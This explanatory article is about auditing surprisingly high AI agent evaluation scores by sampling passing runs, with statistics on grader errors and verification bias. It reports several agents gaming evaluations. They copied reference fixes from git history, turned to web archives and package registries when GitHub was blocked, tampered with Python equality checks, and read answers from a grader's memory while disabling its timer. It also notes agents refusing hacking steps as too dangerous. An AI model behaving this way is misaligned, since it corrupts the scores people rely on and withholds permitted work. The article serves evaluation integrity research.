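# Auditing Unexpectedly Good AI Evaluation Results by Sampling and Reading Passing Runs

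## What a passing run records

An agent evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it has tools and many steps in which to use them. The model can run a command, read the result, change a file and try again. Developers, governments and independent testers use these evaluations to measure skills such as debugging software or finding security holes, as Hamin and Edelman explain in a 2025 overview for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. A program usually checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the share of successes becomes the score. An auditor of passing runs reads the records of attempts the program accepted and works out whether the agent did the job the test's designers intended.

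### One repair task from instruction to grade

Software repair is one of the most familiar agent tasks. *SWE-bench* (2023) set the pattern by pairing real problem reports from GitHub, the code-hosting site, with the changes that each project's programmers had made to resolve them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI picked for quality, and SWE-bench Pro is a later set. One SWE-bench Pro task comes from Ansible, an open-source program for administering many computers at once. The task is to add a function that picks a locale (a machine's language and character settings) in which Ansible can reliably read the output of other programs.

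The instruction is mostly the text of the problem report. The agent also gets a container, which behaves like a separate computer and holds the project's code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes the code as a snapshot from the time somebody filed the report. The agent's environment also includes permissions, which vary between evaluators. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this from run records the others had posted, since it had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation.

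The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it in the environment and passes its work to the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from an evaluation harness, which runs and scores the tests; "harness" below covers both. A score measures the model and its harness together, so the same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

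A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The model writes a message containing a tool call, such as a command to search the code. The harness executes the call and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. In a repair task, the agent submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add.

The grader is the program, set of tests or other model that decides whether a run passes. SWE-bench uses the project's own tests, sorted into two lists. Tests on the first list fail on the old code and pass once the human programmers' fix is applied. Tests on the second list pass both before and after the fix, and check that the agent's patch hasn't broken something else. The grading program restores the code to its starting state, installs it, adds the test files, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The run passes if every test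 on both lists passes. The human fix is the reference solution, the answer that the test's creators consider correct. It was used to help sort the tests, but the grader does not compare the agent's patch with it.

### From runs to a score

The simplest score is the fraction of tasks passed. Evaluators call it pass@1, the chance that an agent solves a task at the first attempt, and many estimate it from a single run per task, which gives a noisy estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times under each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's output.

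Scores can swing much more on single tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which Claude Opus and Qwen both reached 0.80 in their best run. Qwen's other runs did not repeat that result, so comparing only the best runs would make the two models look equal.

With several runs per task, evaluators can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. If an agent passes a task in c of m runs, the task's pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and its pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's figures are the averages over all tasks. The two measures can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

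How much a bad pass distorts a score also depends on the metric. A task that an agent passes once in ten runs contributes 0.1 to pass@1, 0.5 to pass@5 and nothing to pass^5. If that one pass is bad, the error in pass@5 is five times the error in pass@1.

People act on these numbers. A gain of three points might justify adopting a new model, backing a line of research or deploying a system to millions of users, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out. Companies with a good set of tests can decide within days whether to switch to a newly released model. Governments use pass rates to judge how dangerous models are. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models an average success rate of 50% on apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Newer models have long since exceeded that figure, but such tests still rely on the same reasoning.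 The agent has to find a flag, a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and having the flag counts as proof that it broke in. If the agent gets the flag some other way, the model looks more dangerous than the test has shown it to be.

### The grader checks the result and not the route

In the Ansible task, a run by Claude Opus 4.7 passed with full marks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) read the record of this run for *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from the data and evaluation company Scale AI. The agent had used git, the system that stores a project's history, to look up every saved change to the file in question. The container held changes made after the problem report, including the one in which Ansible's programmers had solved the problem. The agent printed that change, which was the reference solution, and copied it.

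The researchers then rebuilt the container without the later history and reran the same model in the same harness. This time the agent wrote the function itself, with a default order of preference among four locales, and imported it into the module that needed it. It tested the function with stand-in modules and checked that the import was in place. This run also passed with full marks.

Each run counts as one pass, but the honest run is evidence that the model can write the function, while the lookup run is evidence only that it can search a project's history. The lookup run doesn't show whether the model could write the function, though it is scored as if it did. The later run showed that the model could.

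The grader worked correctly in both cases. Its tests check how the finished code behaves, so copied code can pass as well as original code. In CAISI's general description, the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, but the grading program rewards code that passes the unit tests. Code that passes often does fix the issue, but it may not, even when the agent has looked nothing up, because tests cover only part of what a patch affects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which an agent's patch passed even though it failed to raise an error that the reference solution correctly raised.

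Anthropic advises against requiring an agent to take certain steps in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee, and a grader that checked for fixed steps would fail them. That is a good reason to grade results, but it also means that nobody has looked at the steps an agent took when the score comes out. The same guidance tells evaluators to build graders that resist bypasses and to read the records of many runs.

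Graders also produce false fails, which are runs they reject even though the agent did the task. In Anthropic's example, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other faults, the grader marked down the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

### What evaluators call it

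An invalid pass is a run that the grader accepted although the agent did not do the intended task by permitted means. The agent may have found the answer, exploited the grader, guessed, or left the work unfinished. The invalid-pass share is the number of invalid passes divided by the number of all passes. Luo and colleagues call these runs unearned passes and their share the integrity gap. CAISI uses the terms "cheating" and "unintended solutions", and AISI also uses "cheating". These terms overlap but are not interchangeable, and the differences affect what each group's figures mean.

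AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or one that the rules forbid, which the agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, so its cheating rates do not directly measure the share of passes that are invalid. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement. In their sense, a model cheats when it solves the task through a gap between what the test should measure and how the test was built, even if it breaks no rule. CAISI's *Background* adds that the model's understanding of the rules does not matter for this purpose, because a result that departs from the evaluator's intent misleads the reader of the score either way.

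Luo and colleagues define unearned passes most broadly, including plainly wrong or incomplete work that a weak grader accepted. They call a pass a violation only when the record shows a mechanism, a deliberate choice to use it, and a bearing on the grade.

The older term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with a numerical reward for success and may find ways to collect the reward without succeeding. In evaluations, it means getting a high score by exploiting the grader, the environment or the rules instead of doing the task. Some invalid passes involve no reward hacking, as when an agent honestly submits a half-finished patch and it passes tests that check too little. From here on, "invalid pass" implies nothing about what the agent intended.

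### What a transcript contains and what it may lack

The transcript, also called a trajectory, trace or log, is the ordered record of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues define it as the opening instructions, followed by the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on to the last reply. This definition holds for harnesses that only add to the conversation. Some harnesses shorten or summarise older messages to save space, so an auditor needs to know which version the model received at a given step.

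A second Ansible task shows how much a transcript can establish that a score can't. GPT-5.6 had to write a module for managing user accounts on a make of network equipment, and its patch passed the tests. In the transcript excerpted by Luo and colleagues, the model listed the history of the module's file and got back a reply that included the later change adding the module. It then ran a second command that printed the finished module and its unit tests. The submitted patch follows the printed code almost line for line, and an automated comparison found that 78% of the identifiers overlapped.

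How much a transcript includes depends on the model and the harness. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, the evaluator METR and other institutions, describes what logs contain. Almost all logs include the inputs (instructions, prompts, user messages) and the model's outputs, including its tool calls. They typically also include metadata such as times, token counts and the model's name. Depending on the set-up, a log may also include the model's written reasoning, the results of its tool calls, file operations, network requests and the raw traffic with the model provider's servers.

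An auditor needs the grade and the reference solution, neither of which is part of the exchange between agent and environment. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the agency gave both to its language-model reviewers. The reviewers had struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded when they lacked the grade, and they had raised false alarms over legitimate work when they lacked the reference solution.

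Reasoning is the most obvious gap in the record. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, but the companies that run them often withhold the original text. According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, ChatGPT displays only a summary of its reasoning, while programs that connect to the model directly receive the full text in encrypted form and cannot read it. Even AISI, a government tester, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

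Sometimes a transcript shows no reasoning because the model wrote none. Claude Opus 4.7 determines how much to write before each action, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating. AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the institute's Inspect evaluation software, notes that GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they treat as easy. An auditor who finds no reasoning before a suspicious command should therefore check whether it was withheld or never written, and should not take its absence as a sign of concealment.

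Other gaps come from logging choices. AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that end in an error. An evaluator who wants them all has to turn that on before the run. Transcripts can also miss network traffic. A command that downloads a web page appears as a tool call, but if the agent runs a longer program that fetches the same page and prints nothing, the transcript may show only that the program ran, unless the environment keeps its own log of connections. Some events, such as the model recalling an answer from training, may leave no trace in any log.

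Outsiders often have no transcript to read. SWE-bench is an exception, because its public repository hosts the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's git history, others could use those logs to assess the effect on published results.

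## Why a surprisingly high score needs as much checking as a low one

Grading errors include false fails, which lower a score, and invalid passes, which raise it. An evaluator who looks for only one kind moves the score in only one direction, even if every correction is right. Evaluators are tempted to look for false fails, because people search for errors when a score is disappointing and feel free to stop when they like it.

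### How the two errors combine

Let s be the share of tasks that the agent truly solved by permitted means. Let g be the false-fail rate, meaning the share of solved tasks that the grader rejects, and let f be the share of unsolved tasks that pass anyway. Then:

observed score = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

The first term counts the solved tasks that the grader accepted, and the second counts the invalid passes.

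Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the grader misjudges 10% of the solved tasks and 10% of the unsolved ones. The grader wrongly rejects 5 solved tasks and wrongly accepts 5 unsolved ones, so the score is still 50%, which is correct even though ten of the verdicts are wrong.

Suppose the evaluators had hoped for a higher score. They read the failed runs, find all 5 false fails and fix the tests that caused them. Each fix is correct, because the agent had done the work in all five cases. But the score rises to 55%, which is further from the true score than before, because the false fails had been offsetting invalid passes that are still counted.

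| What the evaluators repair | Solved tasks that pass | Unsolved tasks that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| False fails only | 50 | 5 | 55% |
| Invalid passes only | 45 | 0 | 45% |
| Both | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The observed score minus the true score is (1 − s)f − sg. Repairing every false fail but no invalid passes leaves an error of (1 − s)f, which can't be negative, so the repaired score is an upper limit on the true score. Repairing every invalid pass but no false fails leaves −sg, which can't be positive, so that score is a lower limit. Either score may still be useful if the evaluator reports it as a limit.

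Fixing only the false fails brings the score closer to the truth when there are more than twice as many false fails as invalid passes. If the agent had solved 90 of the 100 tasks, the same error rates would have produced 9 false fails and 1 invalid pass, for a score of 82%. Fixing the false fails would raise the score to 91%, which is one point too high instead of eight too low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same relation to language models that grade answers, and the algebra holds for any grader with two error rates. If f is the share of wrong answers the grader passes and g is the share of right answers it fails, the errors cancel only when the model's true accuracy, s, equals f / (f + g). The score is too high on average when s is below that point and too low when s is above it. If f is 30% and g is 10%, the grader overrates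 any model whose true accuracy is under 75%. The errors also shrink real differences between models. If both error rates are 10%, a true gap of ten points shows up as a gap of eight.

That last calculation assumes that f is the same for both models, which is risky with agents because whether an unsolved task passes depends partly on the grader and partly on what the agent tries. Suppose two agents each truly solve half the tasks, but one also searches the project's history for answers, which raises its f from 10% to 30%. It scores 65% and the other scores 55%, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell this from a real lead.

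VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, tried to measure how often SWE-bench Pro's grader accepts wrong work and rejects correct work. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model set-ups three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By those judgments, the grader accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, an agent that solves about 26% of tasks would get an accurate score because the errors cancel, but an agent that solves 60% would score only 49%. Fixing only the wrong rejections would raise that score to about 63%, which is much closer to the true 60%.

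The 8.5% probably leaves out most looked-up answers, because Datacurve's judge assessed whether the patch worked, and a fix copied from the project's history works. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of one model's passes on the same benchmark, the model had retrieved the fix. These figures make the usual habit of chasing false fails look sensible, but an evaluator can't decide whether to correct false fails or invalid passes from an estimate of f that misses a class of invalid passes.

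### Why people check the results they dislike

Richard Feynman described this habit in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a graduation speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason why it might be wrong, and usually found one. When their number was close to his, "they didn't look so hard". Published values therefore rose gradually to the correct one over years.

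Feynman cited no source for his account, and the published values collected in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) don't rise steadily as he described. A 1928 measurement was almost identical to Millikan's, one from 1931 was higher than the modern value, and one from 1936 was lower than Millikan's. Only two of the measurements made by other methods seem to have been biased toward Millikan's low figure.

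Documented cases from physics and psychology suggest that errors are more likely to survive when they favour the expected result. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Nichols and Hull measured the pressure of light and matched Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found that the pair had used a wrong constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made several unit conversion errors. With the arithmetic corrected, the disagreement with theory was 10%. Jeng guesses that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their calculations if the same mistakes had spoiled the agreement. Jeng also cites a review by Rosenthal of 21 psychology studies, covering about 140,000 observations, in which roughly two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers.

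Even an honest evaluator who stops looking for errors once the score seems right will tend to leave in place the errors that push it towards the expected value. AI developers usually hope for a high score, so the remaining errors will tend to be invalid passes. Failures are also easier to investigate, because a failed run often comes with an error message or the name of the test that failed, while a passing run gives the evaluator no obvious place to start.

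Some good results raise suspicion at once. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run that gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The staff immediately suspected a fault and found one. But that jump would have put a mid-sized model at the top of the leaderboard. A gain of four points, roughly what the team had hoped for, would be much less likely to prompt an investigation.

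### Verification bias

Medical statisticians use the term partial verification bias for the bias that arises when a patient's result on the test under study affects whether the patient also gets the definitive examination. Screening for prostate cancer is the standard example, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with a blood test for a protein called PSA. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn which of those men have cancer but little about the men below the threshold, some of whom also have cancer.

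If only patients with positive results get the definitive examination, the study finds few of the cancers the test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the test also looks less specific, meaning worse at clearing healthy people. Researchers often fail to notice this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

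In an agent evaluation, the grader corresponds to the blood test and a careful human reading corresponds to the biopsy. Evaluators who read mostly failures have the medical problem in reverse. Suppose that 1,000 runs, with s at 50% and both error rates at 10%, produce 500 passes and 500 failures, and evaluators read all the failures but only a random 50 of the passes. They would find 50 false fails and 450 real ones among the failures, and about 45 valid and 5 invalid passes in the sample.

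If the evaluators simply add up the runs they have read, they count 95 solved runs, of which the grader rejected 50, and 455 unsolved runs, of which it accepted 5. The false-fail rate then appears to be 53% and f appears to be 1%, when both are really 10%. The grader looks far too strict on solved runs and almost always right on unsolved ones, purely because of which runs the evaluators chose to read.

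The evaluators can easily correct this error by counting each pass in the sample ten times, since it stands for ten passes. This brings both estimates back to 10%. Medical statisticians have developed more elaborate versions of the same idea, though *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) still describes the bias as frequent. The correction works because the evaluators read a random sample of 50 passes, and it would be impossible if they had read none.

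### What AI evaluators have checked

The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues uses a running example in which the researchers ran a model ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench. They opened the transcripts for the familiar reason that performance was "unexpectedly low". Some agents had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous, and others had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals, so the team built a language-model screen to find the rest.

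The investigation was a good one, and the guide recommends sampling passes as well as failures, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the guide's own example, though, a low score prompted the investigation.

The choice of what to check had larger consequences in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had created that benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench problems for faults that could make models look worse than they were. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem,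 and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems.

The flaws were mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so the tests crashed on working solutions that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't requested. For example, one task described only one of three related bugs, but its tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had assorted other problems.

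Both narrow and wide tests reject good solutions. Secondary accounts have misreported the findings. The Decoder applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark instead of the 138 problems, and Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026) says wide tests let incorrect solutions through, the reverse of what OpenAI meant.

An audit of problems a model often fails is likely to find tests that are too strict but miss tests that are too weak, because weak tests make a problem easier to pass and so keep it out of the sample. OpenAI's engineers did not review the other 362 problems in this audit, and repairing the narrow and wide tests could only raise scores.

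OpenAI did check successes in another way. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, which was among the first signs that models had seen the answers in training. On one task, the model's reasoning mentioned the release that introduced a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not explicitly ask for. These successes could be recognized as odd only because the work on failures had shown that the tests were unfair.

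Two weeks after OpenAI's post, METR (2026) published a study of the same benchmark that examined passing runs. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's projects without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected many that had passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the original human fixes, the grader's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions.

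Those 24 points don't measure f, because maintainers also reject patches for untidy code, and METR expects that better prompting or a round of feedback would make many of them acceptable. But some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and a review of failed runs would not have found those.

METR's study treated every patch that failed the tests as a real failure, and supported this with a check of only 31 rejected patches, covering 27 problems. The grader had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. This conflicts less with OpenAI's 59.4% than it seems to, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject valid work, and chose problems that models often failed, while METR counted rejected patches that were valid. An agent can face an unfair test and also get the answer wrong. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's audit of failures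 would want to revise scores upwards, while someone who read only METR's study would want to revise them downwards.

OpenAI later looked for both kinds of flaw in SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists both overly strict tests and low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Low coverage was the issue human reviewers picked most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement in any category, so the automated review was weakest at finding the flaw that inflates scores.

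Who does the checking also matters. A leaderboard's operators gain nothing from one entrant's high score. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires entrants to submit transcripts of all passing runs, after its community found several cases of cheating.

### What a surprise is evidence of

A surprisingly high score can be more likely to come from a fault than from a real improvement even if the test rarely goes wrong, so the test's reliability, which evaluators sometimes cite, isn't enough to defend the result. As an invented example, suppose that each time a developer tests a new version of a model, there is a 2% chance that the version has improved enough to gain 15 points, and a 3% chance that a fault, such as a leaked answer, produces the same jump. Assume the two never happen together. In 1,000 tests, the developer would expect 50 jumps, 20 from real improvements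 and 30 from faults, so the chance that any given jump comes from a fault is 60%.

Most of the big jumps in this example are false, even though the test works properly 97% of the time. That figure covers all the tests, including the 950 with no surprising result. The chance that a big jump is real depends on how common real gains of that size are compared with faults.

The same reasoning applies to a drop. Suppose 1% of tests show a real 15-point drop, since developers seldom make a model that much worse, and 4% show a drop of that size caused by a fault, such as a broken tool. Then 1,000 tests produce 10 real drops and 40 caused by faults, so an observed drop is due to a fault 80% of the time. An evaluator can reasonably assume that something broke when a score drops and, with these numbers, also when it leaps.

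The chance that a surprisingly high score is wrong depends heavily on how likely real jumps and faults are to begin with, and large gains are not rare in AI. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a real jump had a probability of 12% and a fault had a probability of 3%, the chance that a given leap came from a fault would be 20%. Not every leap should be dismissed as a mistake, then, but a 20% chance of error is still high for a score that might decide whether a company releases a model.

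Surprise is an imperfect trigger for an audit. In the 100-task example, the score was exactly 50%, including five invalid passes, so an evaluator who expected 50% would have had no reason to check. The invalid passes would cause trouble later, when a new model with a different f was run on the same test.

### Objections to spending time on passes

Low scores may hide under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out what the model can do. The refusals on Cybench and Claude Opus 4.5's low first score on CORE-Bench are examples. This is a strong reason to read failures, and some evaluators argue that it means low scores deserve more attention. Passes still need checking, because an invalid pass can also hide what a model can do, as the copied Ansible fix did until the rerun.

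A related argument is that an inflated score errs on the safe side when a test measures a dangerous capability, such as hacking. On this view, a developer who overestimates the danger will at worst be needlessly cautious, whereas underestimating it could be disastrous.

A developer who needs to show that a model falls below a danger threshold should worry most about false fails. If the score is below the threshold even with the invalid passes counted, the passes may not need reading at all. But no one controls the size of the margin. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, a range so wide that it is of little use to a decision-maker.

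Inflated scores also hide later changes. If a test of a dangerous ability passes every task a model solves and 80% of the tasks it doesn't, a model that truly solves 30% of the tasks scores 86%. A successor that truly solves 60% scores 92%, so the score rises only six points when the ability doubles. In some safety tests, such as those that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, a high score is reassuring, so an invalid pass makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough to deploy.

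Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large sets and recommend sampling. Equal checking therefore means asking the same questions about high and low scores and holding both to the same standard of proof, whichever result people prefer, without having to read every passing run.

Splitting review hours equally between passing and failing runs is a sensible default when the score is near 50%, the evaluators don't know which error is more common, and both kinds of error do about the same harm. Otherwise, the split should be uneven. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing human checks to estimate the true score as precisely as possible. If both error rates are small, the ratio of truly unsolved to truly solved cases checked should be about (1/p − 1) × √(f/g), where p is the observed score, f is the share of unsolved cases marked as passes, and g is the share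 of solved cases marked as failures. If the error rates are equal, the split is even at a score of 50%, and at 80% it is one unsolved case for every four solved ones.

An auditor can't apply this rule directly, because nobody knows which runs are truly solved before reading them. But when a score is high and errors are few, most of the solved runs are among the passes, so the rule suggests spending more of the time on the passes. This is because, at a score of 80%, a given percentage of wrong verdicts among the passes shifts the score four times as far as the same percentage among the failures.

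Differences in checking time can also justify dividing the hours unevenly between passing and failing runs. A batch of failures with the same crash message may take minutes to sort out, while a single pass may take an hour of comparing the agent's patch with the reference solution, so equal hours would produce much more evidence about the failures. Where one mistake is much worse than the other, as with the danger threshold, the extra hours should go to the group of runs where that mistake would occur.

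Evaluators do better to decide how to split their reading between passes and failures before they see the score. Jeng describes a similar precaution taken by the physicist William Fairbank's group after critics suggested that hopes of finding free quarks had biased its calculations. The group added a random number to its data and kept the number hidden until the analysis was finished, then subtracted it. Its earlier results had matched the charges that quark theory predicts, but the new ones did not. An evaluation team can get some of the same protection by writing down in advance how many passes and failures it will read and what would make it exclude a run.

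## Recognising a result that is too good

Evaluators who decide in advance how many runs to read can also write down the score they expect. Without a written forecast, they have no fixed standard for calling a score unexpected, and if they like a score of 60%, they can find reasons why they should have expected it.

### Predicting a range

Earlier models' scores on the same test give a rough estimate of what a new model should score, and the new model's scores on related tests refine it. This works because scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. They then built a program that predicts missing scores and tested it on 27 new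 releases, using only older models' results and a few of each new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model and 4.8 points with five.

Those are median errors, so a range of five points either way would be far too narrow to include nearly all legitimate results. The medians also include each known score as an error of zero, which makes the program look slightly more accurate than it is.

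Any fault in earlier scores carries over into a forecast based on them. If earlier models passed by looking up answers, a new model that does the same will seem normal, while one that solves the tasks itself will seem disappointing. Related tests can also share a leak, so at least one should come from a different source.

Known broken tasks limit how high an honest agent can score. If 20 of a test's 200 tasks are impossible as written, the limit is 90%, and the forecast should cover only the other 180 tasks.

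Suppose the evaluators expect a new model to solve half of those 180 tasks, with one run at each. If each run passes independently with probability p, the number of passes in n runs follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Here the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so about 95% of results should fall between 77 and 103 passes.

That range allows only for luck, but the evaluators are also unsure about p. If p could be anything from 45% to 55%, they should calculate the bottom of the range from 45% and the top from 55%.

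| Assumption | Range of passes | Score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 sound tasks, p is 50% | 77 to 103 | 38.5% to 51.5% |
| 180 sound tasks, p is 45% to 55% | 68 to 112 | 34% to 56% |
| All 200 tasks treated as sound, p is 45% to 55% | 76 to 124 | 38% to 62% |

If the model passes 120 tasks (60%), that is eight more than the top of the range of 68 to 112, and the evaluators should start an audit. If they had forgotten the broken tasks, their range would have reached 62% and they would not have noticed anything unusual.

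Real tasks differ in difficulty, which usually makes the binomial range too wide for repeated runs of the same test. If the agent always passes 60 of the 180 tasks, always fails another 60 and has an even chance of passing each of the rest, the mean is still 90, but the standard deviation drops to 3.9. But the range is too narrow if one cause, such as an overloaded server, affects many tasks at once.

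### A jump that other tests do not show

A model that gets better at repairing software should improve on most tests of software repair. If only one score rises sharply, the test may be the cause. Narrow training can also produce a real improvement on just one test, so the jump justifies an audit but doesn't prove that the score is invalid.

The weekend jump at Poolside was of this kind. While the company was training its coding model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning, the model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by about 20 points, to about 64%. The staff soon found that the first cause was the containers, which held each project's later history, as in the Ansible example from Scale AI's study. In one run, the agent searched that history for a function's name, picked out a promising later change and printed it in full. Someone had reported this leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before, and Poolside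 also found it in Multi-SWE-bench.

The staff removed the later history from the containers, kept reading samples of runs, and found that agents were also looking for the projects on GitHub. On one task from Django, a web framework, the agent tried to download the project's public repository and search its history for the fix. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the set-up and grading programs needed it to install other software, and an agent may have good reason to read the code of a library the project uses.

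With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and the registries from which programmers download finished packages. Some attempts failed. In one of these, an agent tried to download a released copy of the astronomy library Astropy so it could read the file it was supposed to repair.

Some searches were hard to classify. On a graphics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem, and used it for ideas without copying it. Poolside did not count this as clear cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's job.

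Poolside later published scores from the repaired containers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over four runs. A check by a language model and by people found no significant reward hacking. The 15-point difference from the weekend score doesn't measure how much the leaks had added, because the published model may differ from the one in that training run.

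One model scoring far above the others can be as informative as a sudden jump in scores over time. Julien Pourcel's team built a set of hard Python puzzles, each with a checking function that must return "True" for the model's answer. When they tested open-weight models (which anyone can download), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored so far above strong rivals that they inspected the data. They found that the model was often tampering with Python instead of solving the puzzle. For example, it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and a one-character string that gives its length as three.

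The team then tested about 80 models on 250 puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and counted the exploits with a program that analyses code structure. More than 10% of gpt-oss-120b's solutions were exploits, and excluding them removed most of its lead over older models. The model was still a capable solver, so its high score was partly deserved.

### Values that are physically implausible

Some results are suspicious even without a forecast to compare them with. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes an example in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). The grader compared the kernel's output with a correct answer and timed it. o3's code searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait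 for the chip to finish, so the kernel appeared almost infinitely fast. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents working on similar problems reported speedups that sometimes exceeded 1,000 times, again by exploiting the benchmark.

Evaluators can calculate what is possible. A chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes per second, so the shortest possible runtime is:

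T = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU code, includes such a limit for each problem. One problem requires a kernel to move about 126 megabytes, and its limit on an Nvidia B200 chip is 0.06 milliseconds. A measured time below the limit may also mean that the limit is wrong, because the calculation uses the size of the data but ignores its values and can miss legitimate shortcuts. The benchmark's operators therefore review both the limit and the code.

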